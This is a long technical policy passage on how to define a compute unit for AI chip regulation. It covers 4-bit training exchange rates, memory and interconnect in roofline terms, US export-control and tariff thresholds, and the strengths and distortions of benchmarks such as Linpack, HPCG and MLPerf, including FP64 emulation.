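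In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) compared training recipes over runs of up to a trillion tokens. Their best recipe beat Nvidia's 2025 recipe on both models they tested. But when they put every layer of the smaller model into 4 bits, training broke down after about 300 billion tokens. The ranking of recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so experiments as short as those of Kumar and colleagues could not have shown which recipes would hold up in longer runs.

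| Source | Weights | Tokens | Loss above higher-precision training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | just over 1.5% (against 8-bit) |
| *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* | 1.3 billion | 60 billion | 0.59% |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion (55 billion per token) | 20 trillion | under 0.4% (from copies) |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | under 1.2% |
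| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion (3 billion per token) | 1 trillion | under 0.81% |
| *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* | 8 billion | 160 billion | 0.87% to 2.88% |

Models also lose little accuracy when they run at 4 bits after training. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that the larger model solved 52.2% of the problems in a software engineering test at both 4 and 16 bits. On a test of command-line work, its score fell from 24.4% at 16 bits to 22.1% at 4 bits.

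### From loss gaps to an exchange rate

The extra computing needed to close a loss gap gives an exchange rate between number formats. If loss falls with compute as A × C^(−α), closing a gap of g takes (1 + g)^(1/α) times as much computing. Suppose that ten times the computing cuts loss by 10%, which makes α about 0.046. Closing a gap of 0.4% then takes 9% more computing, a gap of 1% takes 24% more, and the worst gap in the table, 2.88%, takes 86% more. A mostly 4-bit run therefore needs between 1.1 and 1.9 operations to match one 16-bit operation. Even if ten times the computing cut loss by only 5%, the worst recipe would need about 3.6 operations.

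This supports the treaty's rule for training runs. Training Nemotron 3 Ultra took about 6.6 × 10^24 operations, counting six per active weight for each token. If 85% of those operations used 4-bit numbers and the rest used 16-bit, scaling each operation by its bit width relative to 16 bits would cut the total to 2.4 × 10^24, even though using the shorter format barely reduced the model's performance.

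Developers cannot yet use 4 bits for everything, so a chip's 4-bit speed should not necessarily count in full. Suppose a B300 performs 85% of its operations at 4 bits and 15% at 16 bits. Its 16-bit speed is only a sixth of its 4-bit speed, so that 15% takes about half of the time. Its average speed is then about 8,600 trillion operations per second, rather than the advertised 15,000. The B200 would average 6,900, so the B300 is 24% faster in this kind of training, compared with 50% faster at 4 bits alone.

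The next table compares TPP with a rough estimate of training value, in H100-equivalents. The estimate assumes that the H100 trains entirely at 8 bits with no loss of quality, and that the newer chips need 9% to 24% more operations to make up for their 4-bit arithmetic. It uses peak speeds and leaves out memory and the parts of a model that need higher precision.

| Chip | TPP | Training value, 15% at 16 bits | Training value, 15% at 8 bits |
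|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 2.5 | 2.8–3.2 | 3.5–4.0 |
| B300 | 3.8 | 3.5–4.0 | 4.7–5.3 |
| Rubin | 8.8 | 6.6–7.5 | 12–14 |

On Rubin, the recipe with 15% at 16 bits would be slower than training entirely at 8 bits, so a developer would not use it. If the 16-bit layers can run at 8 bits instead, as Nvidia's researchers suggest, Rubin provides considerably more training compute than its TPP indicates.

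Counting by bits is therefore a tolerable approximation for these chips, though it probably undervalues them as developers move more work to short formats. Counting operations one for one would give the B300 7.6 H100-equivalents, which is too many on either estimate, and counting sixteen for one would give it 2.5, which is too few. A 4-bit operation can reasonably count in full once a developer has used it in training, and at a discount when it is only part of a chip's advertised speed.

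The discount will need revising as recipes improve, so a regulator should record each chip's dense speed in every format as well as its final score, and put the exchange rates in a schedule it can amend. It could then recalculate every registered chip's score without asking the owners for new information.

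## Deciding whether memory and chip-to-chip links count

Nvidia's H20 has about 15% of the H100's speed in each number format, so exchange rates between formats don't change how the two chips compare. But the H20 can still generate text faster when serving only a few users because of its memory bandwidth. A unit meant to represent useful work therefore has to give some weight to memory, and perhaps to the links between chips. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside the processor, also accounts for half the production cost of an AI chip, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026).

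### The roofline model

Engineers estimate how fast a chip can do a particular job with the roofline model:

attainable speed = the lesser of peak speed and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Operations per byte is the number of arithmetic operations a job does for each byte it fetches from memory. As this number grows, attainable speed rises until it reaches the chip's peak, then stays flat. The graph looks like a roofline, which gives the roofline model its name. At 16-bit precision, an H100 reaches its peak at 295 operations per byte and an H20 at 37. The table gives attainable speeds in trillions of 16-bit operations per second.

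| Operations per byte | H100 | H20 | H20 in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.35 | 4.0 | 1.19 |
| 37 | 124 | 148 | 1.19 |
| 44 | 148 | 148 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 335 | 148 | 0.44 |
| 300 or more | 990 | 148 | 0.15 |

The same H20 is worth 1.19 H100s on one job and 0.15 on another, a factor of eight.

Training and prefill, the stage when the chip reads a user's prompt, belong at the bottom of the table. During decode, when the chip writes replies, the operations per byte with 16-bit weights roughly equal the number of users it serves at once. By that estimate, the H20 outperforms the H100 at decode with up to 44 users.

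Long conversations extend the H20's advantage. The chip keeps a cache of intermediate results for each user and reads it again for every new token, and users can't share a cache the way they share the model's weights. *SHIP*, a 2026 paper by Bitar, Vayalapra and other engineers from the chip maker Groq, shows that this limits operations per byte however many users the chip serves. For a model shaped like Meta's Llama 3 70B, at 16 bits and with conversations of about 33,000 tokens, each new token takes about 226 billion operations and requires reading 10.7 billion bytes of cache. That limits the chip to about 21 operations per byte, so the roofline puts the H20 ahead of the H100 for any number of users.

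How much memory matters depends on what the rule is for. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argued that US controls aimed to limit the training of frontier models, while running models was becoming central to improving their capabilities. A rule meant only to limit training can more safely ignore the H20's memory than one that also covers running models.

The roofline is the upper limit on a chip's speed, and software affects how close the chip gets to it. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports tests on the L4, a small Nvidia data-centre card. Generating one token took 62.3 milliseconds with 16-bit weights, close to the limit set by memory. Using 4-bit weights should have cut that to about 16 milliseconds, but two common software methods took 59.4 and 45.2 milliseconds. A third, with code tuned for that generation of chip, took 17.4 milliseconds. An owner can install better software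 later, so a regulator has some reason to use the roofline.

Counting only arithmetic or only memory bandwidth may not be enough, because the two don't reliably grow together. Arithmetic circuits fill a chip's area, but the connections to HBM sit along its edge, as *RPU* (2026) explains. Doubling the sides of a square chip quadruples its area but only doubles its edge. In practice, the ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth rose from 156 16-bit operations per byte on the A100 to 295 on the H100 and 312 on the B300, then fell to 182 on Rubin.

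### What the links add

Splitting a model across chips adds another limit. Suppose an operator trains a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B and divides each of its 126 layers among eight H100s. In the forward pass, each chip does about 800 million operations per token on its share of a layer, which takes 0.81 microseconds at peak speed.

The chips must then combine their partial results, which they do twice per layer. This model represents each token as 16,384 two-byte numbers. With the usual method, each chip sends 1.75 times the data being combined, or about 115,000 bytes per token per layer.

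An H100's links carry 450 billion bytes per second in each direction, so sending the data takes about 0.25 microseconds. Sending it over a 400-gigabit network connection, the kind that joins separate servers, would take 2.3 microseconds. If the chip can't calculate while it waits, it spends 76% of its time calculating with the fast links and 26% with the slow ones.

Operators avoid much of this delay by dividing layers only among chips with fast links and using methods that need less traffic between groups of chips. IFP notes that most training doesn't need a large fast-linked group, but running a very large model for users who want quick replies can. Nvidia reported that the H200's utilisation fell by a factor of 3.5 when such work was spread from 8 chips to 64 over poor networking. Industry experts told IFP that smaller models have little or no such drop.

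Nvidia's NVL72 joins 72 chips with fast links in one rack, and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs across several racks. An operator can use either system somewhat like one very large chip. One 910C has 30% of the 16-bit speed of a B200, but the full Huawei system has 1.6 times the speed of an NVL72 with B200s. Which company's hardware ranks as faster therefore depends on whether chips or systems are compared.

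A rule should define "one chip" and say that it counts the package. A B200 is a package of two pieces of silicon, called dies. The package is well over the January 2026 US rule's limits on TPP and memory bandwidth, but each die counted separately would be under both, at 20,000 TPP and 4,000 gigabytes per second.

The number of chips linked together is a poor basis for a chip's score because owners can change it. According to IFP, Nvidia advertised its Hopper-generation link switch in 2023 as able to join 256 chips but now advertises it for eight, possibly after disabling larger groups in firmware. In 2020, Google joined two eight-chip A100 servers into a group of sixteen. An inspector can determine the speed of a chip's own links from the hardware, so the compute unit can include that speed, while group size belongs in the rules for clusters.

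### One composite score

A drafter could keep the convenience of a single score like TPP and blend memory into it, but would have to choose both the weights and the kind of average. The next table gives equal weight to 16-bit speed and memory bandwidth, each measured relative to an H100. For the Groq chip, it uses the bandwidth of the on-die memory.

| Chip | Harmonic mean | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
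|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Rubin | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| H20 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Groq, first generation | 0.38 | 2.1 | 12 |

The choice hardly matters for balanced chips and matters enormously for lopsided ones, which are the chips that a composite is supposed to handle.

The harmonic mean has the strongest justification because it measures how fast a chip finishes a fixed job. Suppose an H100 spends one hour reading prompts and one hour writing replies. An H20 would need 6.7 hours for the same prompts and 0.84 hours for the same replies. That is about 7.5 hours instead of two, so the H20 counts as 0.27 of an H100.

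But an owner can buy both chips and divide the work. If the H100 reads every prompt and the H20 writes every reply, the pair finishes one job an hour, twice the rate of the H100 alone, ignoring the time needed to transfer caches between them. Adding the H20 therefore raises output as much as adding a second H100 would, yet under the composite it counts as about a quarter of an H100.

Chip designers are moving towards this division of labour. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, describe mainstream GPUs as having too much arithmetic capacity and too little memory for writing replies. Semiconductor Engineering's *Heterogeneous System With Specialized HW For Disaggregated LLM Inference* (2025) reports simulations of clusters in which one type of chip read prompts and another wrote replies. These clusters matched the performance of conventional ones with hardware that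 cost 19% to 41% less. As such clusters become more common, regulators will learn less from a composite measure about what a chip adds.

### Separate limits

A rule can instead limit arithmetic and bandwidth separately. It must then specify whether it restricts chips that exceed both limits or chips that exceed either.

The US controls of October 2022 covered a chip only if it had both at least 600 gigabytes per second of link bandwidth and the equivalent of at least 4,800 TPP (*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, 2026). A chipmaker could therefore avoid the controls by reducing whichever of the two its customers would miss less. Nvidia did this with the A800, which had slower links.

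In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security set a separate limit on memory bandwidth. A chip bound for China does not qualify for case-by-case review if it reaches either 21,000 TPP or 6,500 gigabytes per second of total DRAM bandwidth. (DRAM is ordinary computer memory, held in separate chips from the processor, and HBM is a fast form of it.) Exporters must also report the chip's link bandwidth, peak power and amount of DRAM in the package, but the rule does not limit these.

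AMD's MI325X scores about 20,920 TPP, 0.4% under the limit of 21,000, and its memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second is 8% under the bandwidth limit. The Bureau named the chip as an example of what the rule covers, so it is hard to believe that the 21,000 limit came from an independent judgement about how much arithmetic is dangerous.

A tariff from the same month tracks particular products even more closely. Under the proclamation in the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), the 25% duty applies to chips in either of two bands:

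- TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, with DRAM bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second
- TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with DRAM bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second

*A Mixed Bag of Chips* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, says that the bands are designed to capture chips such as the H200 and the MI325X, and that the tariff lets the government collect a 25% premium on the sales to China it now permits. Chips bound for China must first come to the United States for testing. Imports for American data centres and several other domestic uses are exempt.

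| Chip | TPP | DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Under both export limits | In a tariff band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | yes | no |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | yes | no |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | yes | yes |
| MI325X | 20,920 | 6,000 | yes | yes |
| B300 | 60,000 | 8,000 | no | no |
| Groq, first generation | 6,000 | 0 | yes | no |

The tariff excludes the H100 because its memory is slower than the H200's, and the B300 because it is too fast. The tariff's bands are reasonable for a tax on two products but unsuitable for a rule meant to measure computing.

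The zero for Groq's chip is a more serious problem. The chip's main memory is on the processor die, so it has no DRAM bandwidth to report. The servers around it contain DRAM, but the chip reaches that over a system bus, which the Bureau counts as interconnect. The chip reads its own memory at 80,000 gigabytes per second, more than twelve times the January limit, yet that limit doesn't apply. A composite metric that included DRAM bandwidth in a harmonic or geometric mean would be even worse, because any number of these chips would score zero.

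Another gap in the definition is that bandwidth to DRAM that a chip reaches over its links doesn't count as DRAM bandwidth if the exporter includes it in the interconnect figure, which has no limit. A maker could therefore stay under 6,500 by moving memory into a shared pool. Officials would see the interconnect figure and could still refuse the licence, but a treaty or statute with an automatic threshold would not give them that discretion. The tariff also uses the phrase "total DRAM bandwidth" but always excludes remote memory, so the two texts could give different figures for the same chip.

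Separate limits can still work better than a limit on arithmetic alone. Ning and Wentzlaff (2025), in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, searched for designs that complied with earlier US limits on TPP, device bandwidth and performance density. Their best designs were 4% faster than a restricted chip at reading prompts and 27% faster at writing replies. When they also limited other design features, the spread in performance among chips that met the same criteria narrowed by a factor of up to 42.4.

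### A score for each type of work

The remaining design scores a chip's speed on each of several standard jobs and sets a threshold for each job. The scores are calculated from the roofline. The table uses 16-bit arithmetic and counts whichever memory holds the model's weights, even if it is not DRAM. All figures are in H100-equivalents.

| Chip | TPP alone | Training | Writing replies, 1 operation per byte | Writing replies, 30 operations per byte |
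|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| H200 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| MI325X | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| B300 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Rubin | 8.8 | 4.0 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Groq, first generation | 0.38 | 0.19 | 24 | 1.9 |

This handles the H20 well. It also gives Groq's chip a sensible score for training and a high one for generating replies, though how high depends on the job. At 30 operations per byte, the chip's modest arithmetic capacity limits it, and its score falls from 24 to 1.9. Operators do work at different points on this scale. SemiAnalysis' *Ultra High Interactivity on Nvidia* describes how serving more users together raises each chip's total output but typically makes each user wait longer. A drafter therefore has to write the number of users, or the operations per byte, into the definition of the job.

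The score of 24 is also an upper bound, because it leaves out the links. Groq's chip has so little memory that it can read all of it in 2.9 microseconds, while an H100 with 80 gigabytes takes about 24 milliseconds. Bitar and colleagues give a delay of 0.3 microseconds for each hop between Groq chips, and messages within a group of 72 need up to three hops. Three hops take 0.9 microseconds, which is almost a third of the Groq chip's read time but would be negligible beside the H100's.

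Even the group of 72 has only 16.56 gigabytes of memory. For this type of chip, the rule should record memory capacity and link delay as well as bandwidth.

### Separate measures for each architecture

Some would go further and give each kind of chip its own measures, arguing that the present ones were developed around GPUs and lose their meaning for other chips. HBM bandwidth, for example, can't be used to assess a chip without HBM. Even operations may not be comparable across chips. FuriosaAI, a Korean chip maker, builds its processor around a more general calculation than the usual matrix multiplication, and its supporters say that each operation does more with the data it fetches.

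Different chip designs face different obstacles. GPUs lose much of their peak speed to low utilisation, Groq's chips are short of memory, and Cerebras, which makes processors the size of a dinner plate, depends on a special manufacturing process. A forecaster who tracks each architecture separately will probably notice sooner when one of these obstacles is overcome.

The case for separate classes of chip is good for monitoring but weaker for a legal unit. Officials would have to decide which class each chip belonged to, and makers would design chips to fall into the most lenient one. Hybrid chips would cause constant disputes, and they are likely, since Nvidia has licensed Groq's technology. Calculating a country's total would still require conversion rates between the classes. New designs would go unmeasured until someone wrote a schedule for them, perhaps just when regulators most needed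 a figure.

In *America's Commercial Sanctions on China Could Get Much Worse*, Bill Drexel of CNAS, a Washington think tank, called a limit on computing power alone simpler than looking for a "sweet spot between computing power and interconnect bandwidth". But such a limit would also restrict less powerful chips, possibly including those in gaming PCs.

The Bureau's November 2026 limit on data centres counts TPP alone, so it treats 2,000 first-generation Groq chips the same as 760 H100s. Together, the Groq chips would have half the H100s' 16-bit arithmetic throughput and 63 times their memory bandwidth.

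Scoring chips by type of work gives most of the benefit of separate measures without sorting chips into classes. A rule about training can score arithmetic alone and cover chip-to-chip links in its provisions on clusters. A rule that also covers running models needs a second score for generating replies, and should apply when a chip exceeds either threshold. An inspector can make the measurements for both scores on any architecture, provided the register records the size and speed of every memory that can hold a model's weights, whether on or off the die.

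## Choosing between specification-sheet speed and measured speed

Scores for different types of work can come from the speeds that chip makers publish. A regulator can read those speeds off a data sheet without access to the machine, but the machine may never reach them in real work. The alternative is a benchmark, a standard task that someone runs and times. It measures work the machine did, but engineers can tune hardware and software to do well on it.

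A chip's peak speed is the product of its core count, clock speed and operations per cycle. The LX2, a Chinese processor, has 304 cores that run at 1.55 billion cycles per second, and each core can do 128 operations on 64-bit numbers per cycle, which gives a peak of 60.3 trillion operations per second (Lockwood, 2026, *ISC'26 recap*). LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, has about 45,000 of these chips and a peak of 2.74 exaflop/s (2.74 × 10^18 operations per second). It reaches 80% of that peak on one well-known benchmark and 0.8% on another.

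### What Linpack counts

The 80% comes from High Performance Linpack (HPL), the benchmark behind the TOP500, a list of the fastest supercomputers published every June and November. HPL measures how long a machine takes to solve n equations in n unknowns, with almost every coefficient non-zero. The operator chooses n, usually large enough to fill most of the memory.

The method, LU factorisation, is an organised version of the elimination that pupils learn at school. Removing the first unknown changes about n² coefficients, and each change takes one multiplication and one subtraction. Removing the next changes about (n − 1)², and so on. Adding these up gives roughly 2n³/3 operations, so

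HPL speed = (2n³/3 + smaller terms) ÷ time taken

With 20 million unknowns, the count is 5.3 × 10^21 operations. At its HPL speed of 2.198 exaflop/s, LineShine would need about 40 minutes.

HPL's score is calculated from a fixed number of operations for each problem size, however many the machine performs. A method that needs fewer operations would raise the score with no change in the hardware. Strassen's method, for example, multiplies large matrices by splitting each into four blocks and doing seven block multiplications instead of the usual eight. If we ignore the extra additions, three rounds of splitting cut the work by a third and would raise the score by 49%, possibly above the machine's peak speed.

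TOP500 restricts how entrants may run the Linpack benchmark so that scores stay comparable. They must use LU factorisation with partial pivoting, a reordering of the equations that limits rounding errors. They may not use Strassen's method, solve the equations at low precision and then refine the answer, or emulate floating-point arithmetic in software with integer arithmetic. The rules also disqualify any machine built mainly to score well on Linpack.

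### The same machines on other benchmarks

LineShine's 0.8% comes from HPCG (High Performance Conjugate Gradient), which also solves a set of equations, but each equation has at most 27 non-zero coefficients. Simulations produce equations like this when each point on a grid interacts only with its neighbours. For each coefficient, the machine typically reads an eight-byte value and a four-byte position, then does one multiplication and one addition, which works out to one operation for every six bytes.

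The roofline model predicts the result quite well. An LX2 reads 4 trillion bytes per second, which limits it to 0.67 trillion operations per second on HPCG, or 1.1% of its peak. HPCG therefore mostly measures memory bandwidth.

HPL-MxP, the mixed-precision version of Linpack, instead rewards fast low-precision arithmetic. The machine first solves the equations at low precision, then corrects the answer in 64-bit arithmetic. According to HPL-AI, the benchmark's site, a run is invalid if the correction takes more than 50 rounds. The score uses the same operation count as HPL, as though the machine had done everything in 64-bit arithmetic.

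The scores and ranks in the table come from TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). HPL and HPL-MxP scores are in exaflop/s, and HPCG scores are in petaflop/s, a unit a thousand times smaller.

| System | HPL | HPCG | HPL-MxP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | 2.198 (1st) | 22.00 (1st) | 7.92 (4th) |
| El Capitan (US) | 1.809 (2nd) | 17.41 (2nd) | 16.7 (1st) |
| Frontier (US) | 1.353 (3rd) | 14.05 (4th) | 11.4 (3rd) |
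| Aurora (US) | 1.012 (4th) | 5.61 (6th) | 11.6 (2nd) |

LineShine is 22% faster than El Capitan on HPL but less than half as fast on HPL-MxP. Japan's Fugaku is ninth on HPL, with a fifth of LineShine's score, but third on HPCG, with 73% of LineShine's score. The leaders kept these places on all three rankings in November, according to *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026), a Russian trade report from Открытые системы.

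The LX2's design explains most of LineShine's drop. In Lockwood's comparison, the LX2 has 90% of an H100's matrix speed at 64 bits but only 24% at 16 bits. In 16-bit arithmetic, LineShine is equivalent to about 11,000 H100s, fewer than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. The TOP500 would mislead a regulator looking for the computers most useful for AI, partly because it ranks by 64-bit speed. Lockwood notes that giant AI systems are also missing from the list, since owners decide whether to submit.

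HPL-MxP is a better guide to AI hardware, but a machine can raise its score by using lower-precision arithmetic. The low-precision stage needs about n³ operations and each round of correction only about n², so that first stage takes nearly all the time in a large run. As Lockwood explains, halving the bits per number in that stage roughly doubles the score, though the machine solves the same problem to the same accuracy. Entries with 8-bit arithmetic began to appear around November 2025. The organisers had designed the benchmark to credit a correct answer, but they then restricted how machines could reach it by setting a minimum of 16 bits.

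### Emulating 64-bit arithmetic

The same difficulty arises with a single chip, Nvidia's Rubin. Dataconomy reports that its native 64-bit speed is 33 trillion operations per second, no faster than the H100 in 2022. Nvidia says Rubin can multiply 64-bit matrices at up to 200 trillion operations per second with emulation software.

The software uses the Ozaki scheme, which Katsuhisa Ozaki and colleagues proposed in 2012. The original version cuts each long number into short slices, multiplies the slices, and adds the results with the right shifts. For example, hardware that can handle only two digits at a time can multiply 1,234 by 5,678 by calculating 12 × 56, 12 × 78, 34 × 56 and 34 × 78. Adding the right number of zeros to each result and summing them gives exactly 7,006,652. A chip does this for whole matrices, with slices short enough for its 8-bit units.

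A newer version, Ozaki scheme II, uses remainders. To multiply 12 by 13, for example, it could take the remainders of both numbers after division by 5, 7 and 9. Multiplying each pair of remainders, then dividing by the same divisor again, leaves 1, 2 and 3. The only number below 315 (5 × 7 × 9) with those three remainders is 156, the right answer. This method needs one multiplication of short numbers per divisor, whereas with slices the number of multiplications grows roughly with the square of the number of slices.

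Counting bits gives a rough limit on how much emulating FP64 with 8-bit integers can speed up matrix multiplication. Multiplying two numbers with 53 significant bits, the precision of FP64, gives up to 106 bits, and adding thousands of such products takes about a dozen more. Each 8-bit divisor supplies almost 8 of those bits, so a chip needs about 15 8-bit matrix products to replace one FP64 product. On the H100, 8-bit integer arithmetic is about 30 times as fast as FP64, so emulation could at best double the speed. *Performance and Numerical Aspects of Decompositional Factorizations with FP64 Floating-Point Emulation* (2025) reports a ratio well over 100 for Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation, which raises the limit to about seven times the FP64 speed.

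The gain from emulation can look much larger on a chip whose native 64-bit arithmetic is very slow. Hoefler (2026), in *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need*, reports that emulation is up to 83 times as fast as native arithmetic on the B300, which natively performs only a little over a trillion 64-bit operations per second.

The accuracy of emulation depends on the data. If a row of a matrix has both very large and very small numbers, slices that fit the large ones can cut off digits of the small ones, and the software needs more slices to keep them. Nvidia's library inspects the matrices first, chooses the precision, and returns to native arithmetic when emulation would not help. Nvidia says this guarantees accuracy at least as good as native FP64. In its tests on BerkeleyGW, a program that calculates how electrons behave in materials, the default settings matched native accuracy.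 Argonne National Laboratory's *Evaluating FP64 and FP32 Emulation* describes a project to determine when the method is safe and when its hidden drawbacks outweigh its speed.

In November, *AMD touts the advantages of native FP64 for HPC* (Kampman, 2026) reported AMD's main objection, that emulation suits fewer than 10% of supercomputing workloads, along with its claim that emulation triples memory use. Four days earlier, NVIDIA (2026) had said that many simulations spend most of their time multiplying dense matrices. Both companies could be right, because "many" simulations may still be a small share of the total. The Ozaki scheme speeds up only matrix multiplication, so it does almost nothing for a task like HPCG.

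AMD (2026), which has a commercial interest in this comparison, projects that its MI430X will perform more than 200 trillion native 64-bit operations per second. A data sheet with a single row for 64-bit speed could therefore list about 200 trillion operations per second for both the MI430X and Nvidia's Rubin, although Rubin would reach that speed only when multiplying matrices.

HPL consists almost entirely of matrix multiplication, so emulation would greatly raise its scores. Nvidia's own version of the benchmark offers emulation as an option, according to *Nvidia and fp64?*, a thread on its developer forum. The TOP500's rules bar emulation "using integer arithmetic", but that wording is becoming outdated. Nvidia has since cut the 8-bit integer speed of its newer chips, and *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura,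 2026) adapts the method to 8-bit floating-point units. An entrant could argue that the ban doesn't cover this version. The rules' requirement for double-precision operations probably still excludes it, but a drafter would do better to explicitly cover emulation on any type of circuit.

### Crediting the hardware or the answer

TechBriefly (2026) reported that Nvidia's Dan Ernst defends the emulated figure by saying "it's still FP64", only constructed differently. That is reasonable for a scientist who needs the product of two matrices, but less clearly so for a regulator, because a compute unit can count either the operations the circuits can perform or the result the user gets.

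Under a hypothetical limit of 100 trillion 64-bit operations per second, Rubin would be well below the limit, at 33 trillion, if we counted only the 64-bit operations its hardware performs directly, but at twice the limit if we counted every result with 64-bit accuracy, however the chip computed it. With the second method, a software update could also push chips over the limit after their owners had bought them, which is undesirable in a rule about hardware.

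TPP largely avoids the problem because it uses a chip's highest score in any format. Suppose a chip performs R operations per second at 8 bits, for a score of 8R. Emulating one 64-bit operation takes about 15 of these operations, so the chip's emulated 64-bit speed is at most about R/15, for a score of at most 64R/15, or about 4.3R. Emulation can't raise the chip's TPP because TPP already counts the 8-bit operations that emulation uses. But it can raise a chip's score under a unit that counts only 64-bit operations, such as weighted teraflops, the US unit of 2006, whose weights were based partly on Linpack results.

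A unit for hardware should count the operations a chip performs natively, in every number format it supports. The regulator still needs a measure of what those operations achieve, which benchmarks provide if nobody has manipulated the test.

### Tuning for the test

People have long presented performance figures in misleading ways. In 1991 David Bailey, a computer scientist at NASA, published the satirical guide *Twelve Ways to Fool the Masses When Giving Performance Results on Parallel Computers*. His advice included quoting 32-bit results without mentioning 64-bit ones, presenting the speed of a program's inner loop as the speed of the whole program, and comparing a new machine with old code on an obsolete one. He also suggested basing the operation count on the parallel program, which may do a lot of unnecessary arithmetic, instead of the best sequential one. HPL's fixed operation count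 prevents that last trick, but most of the others still work on readers who see only the headline number.

Tuning can distort a benchmark even when nobody breaks a rule. In 1989, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an industry consortium, released a set of ten programs to compare processors. One of them, matrix300, multiplied matrices and spent 99% of its time on a single line of code. An IBM compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the processor, rearranged this computation to reuse data already in fast memory, which made the program run nine times as fast on the same machine.

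The rearrangement was a real improvement, and engineers still use it. But SPEC's overall score was the geometric mean of the ten results, so speeding up one program ninefold multiplied the score by 9^(1/10), an increase of about 25%, with no gain on the other nine. SPEC dropped matrix300 from its next set of programs in 1992.

In early 2024, SPEC marked more than 2,600 published results as non-compliant because an Intel compiler had used advance knowledge of one benchmark program and its data. SPEC's rules require an optimisation to help a wider class of programs, but SPEC found that this one had little use outside the benchmark program, which converts XML documents. The compiler versions dated from 2022 and 2023, so some of the results had stood for more than a year, even though the benchmark's rules were published and competitors had good reason to check.

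A company near a legal limit wants a low score, whereas the TOP500 and SPEC rules are designed to catch exaggeration because their entrants want high ones. A low score is also much easier to get. The company can use untuned software, choose an awkward problem size or run its chips slowly, and it is hard to prove that it did so on purpose.

A country can also keep its machines out of a voluntary benchmark. China stopped submitting its fastest machines to the TOP500 list of supercomputers around 2021, after the United States put several Chinese supercomputing organisations on a trade blacklist. Two of China's largest machines then appeared in scientific papers but never in the TOP500, according to Tom's Hardware. At a conference in June 2026, James Lin of Shanghai Jiao Tong University showed a slide that matched Chinese entries on the list with institutions on the blacklist. A voluntary benchmark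 will lose its most relevant entrants once a government uses the scores against them, though Lockwood's description of the TOP500 as a "hitlist" may be too strong.

### MLPerf and time to a quality target

MLPerf, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, is the benchmark closest to what an AI rule needs. Each of its training tests specifies a model, a dataset and a quality target, such as a given loss on text the model has not trained on. The score is the time a system takes to reach the target. Because training involves chance, entrants run each test several times, and MLCommons drops the fastest and slowest runs before averaging.

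In MLPerf's closed division, everyone trains the same model in essentially the same way but can choose the software and any approved number format. In the open division, entrants can change the model or the training method, so the results also reflect better algorithms. A unit that measures only hardware has to be based on closed-division results, because the rule's threshold accounts for better algorithms separately.

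Measuring the time it takes to train a model to a set target removes the need for conversion factors between number formats. If 4-bit arithmetic makes each step faster but the model needs more steps, the measured time includes both effects. It also reflects the performance of memory and the links between chips, to the extent that the task uses them.

Measured speed is a less stable unit because it can change while the chips stay the same. In the November 2025 MLPerf round, Nvidia completed the Llama 3.1 405B training test in 18.79 minutes with 2,560 Blackwell chips, which it said was 45% faster than its result six months earlier with 2,496. Allowing for the slightly larger chip count, each chip did about 41% more work per minute, thanks to better software and the move to 4-bit arithmetic. If a law had measured clusters by their latest MLPerf score, a cluster's rating could have risen by about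 two-fifths in six months with no new chips.

The test is also too short to show problems that appear late in training, like the breakdown that Agrusa and colleagues saw when every layer ran in 4 bits. Ten minutes on 5,000 chips is less than 1,000 chip-hours, while Meta needed tens of millions to train the real model. MLCommons has to replace its tasks as the field changes, too. The same round replaced BERT, a language model from 2018, with a small version of Llama 3.1, which ended the series of scores on the old task.

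Twenty organisations took part in that round, mostly server makers and cloud companies using Nvidia or AMD chips. Huawei, Amazon and Cerebras did not enter, and neither did Google, though it had submitted results for its own chips six months earlier. A regulator relying on that round would have had no score for Huawei's Ascend 910C or Google's Ironwood, the chips for which a comparison with the H100 would be most useful.

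### When measuring is worth the cost

Running a benchmark costs little compared with preparing for it. A 40-minute Linpack run on LineShine, which draws 42 megawatts, would use about 28 megawatt-hours of electricity, or a few thousand dollars' worth at ordinary prices. The main expenses are engineers skilled enough to get good performance from an unfamiliar chip, and machines that can't do other work during the preparation. A laboratory can limit these expenses by testing each chip model once, on a small system, and applying the result to every chip of that model. Testing every owner's cluster would cost far more, and the results would also depend on how well each owner runs its cluster.

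Measuring speed may add little for successive GPUs from one maker. Published speeds distort a count in H100-equivalents only when a new chip's utilisation differs from the H100's. If an H100 achieves 40% of its peak on a training task and the new chip also achieves 40%, published speeds give the right ratio between them. If the new chip achieves 60%, published speeds understate its speed relative to the H100 by a third. An error of that size might justify a test when a chip is close to a threshold, or when its design is so unusual that no one can predict its utilisation.

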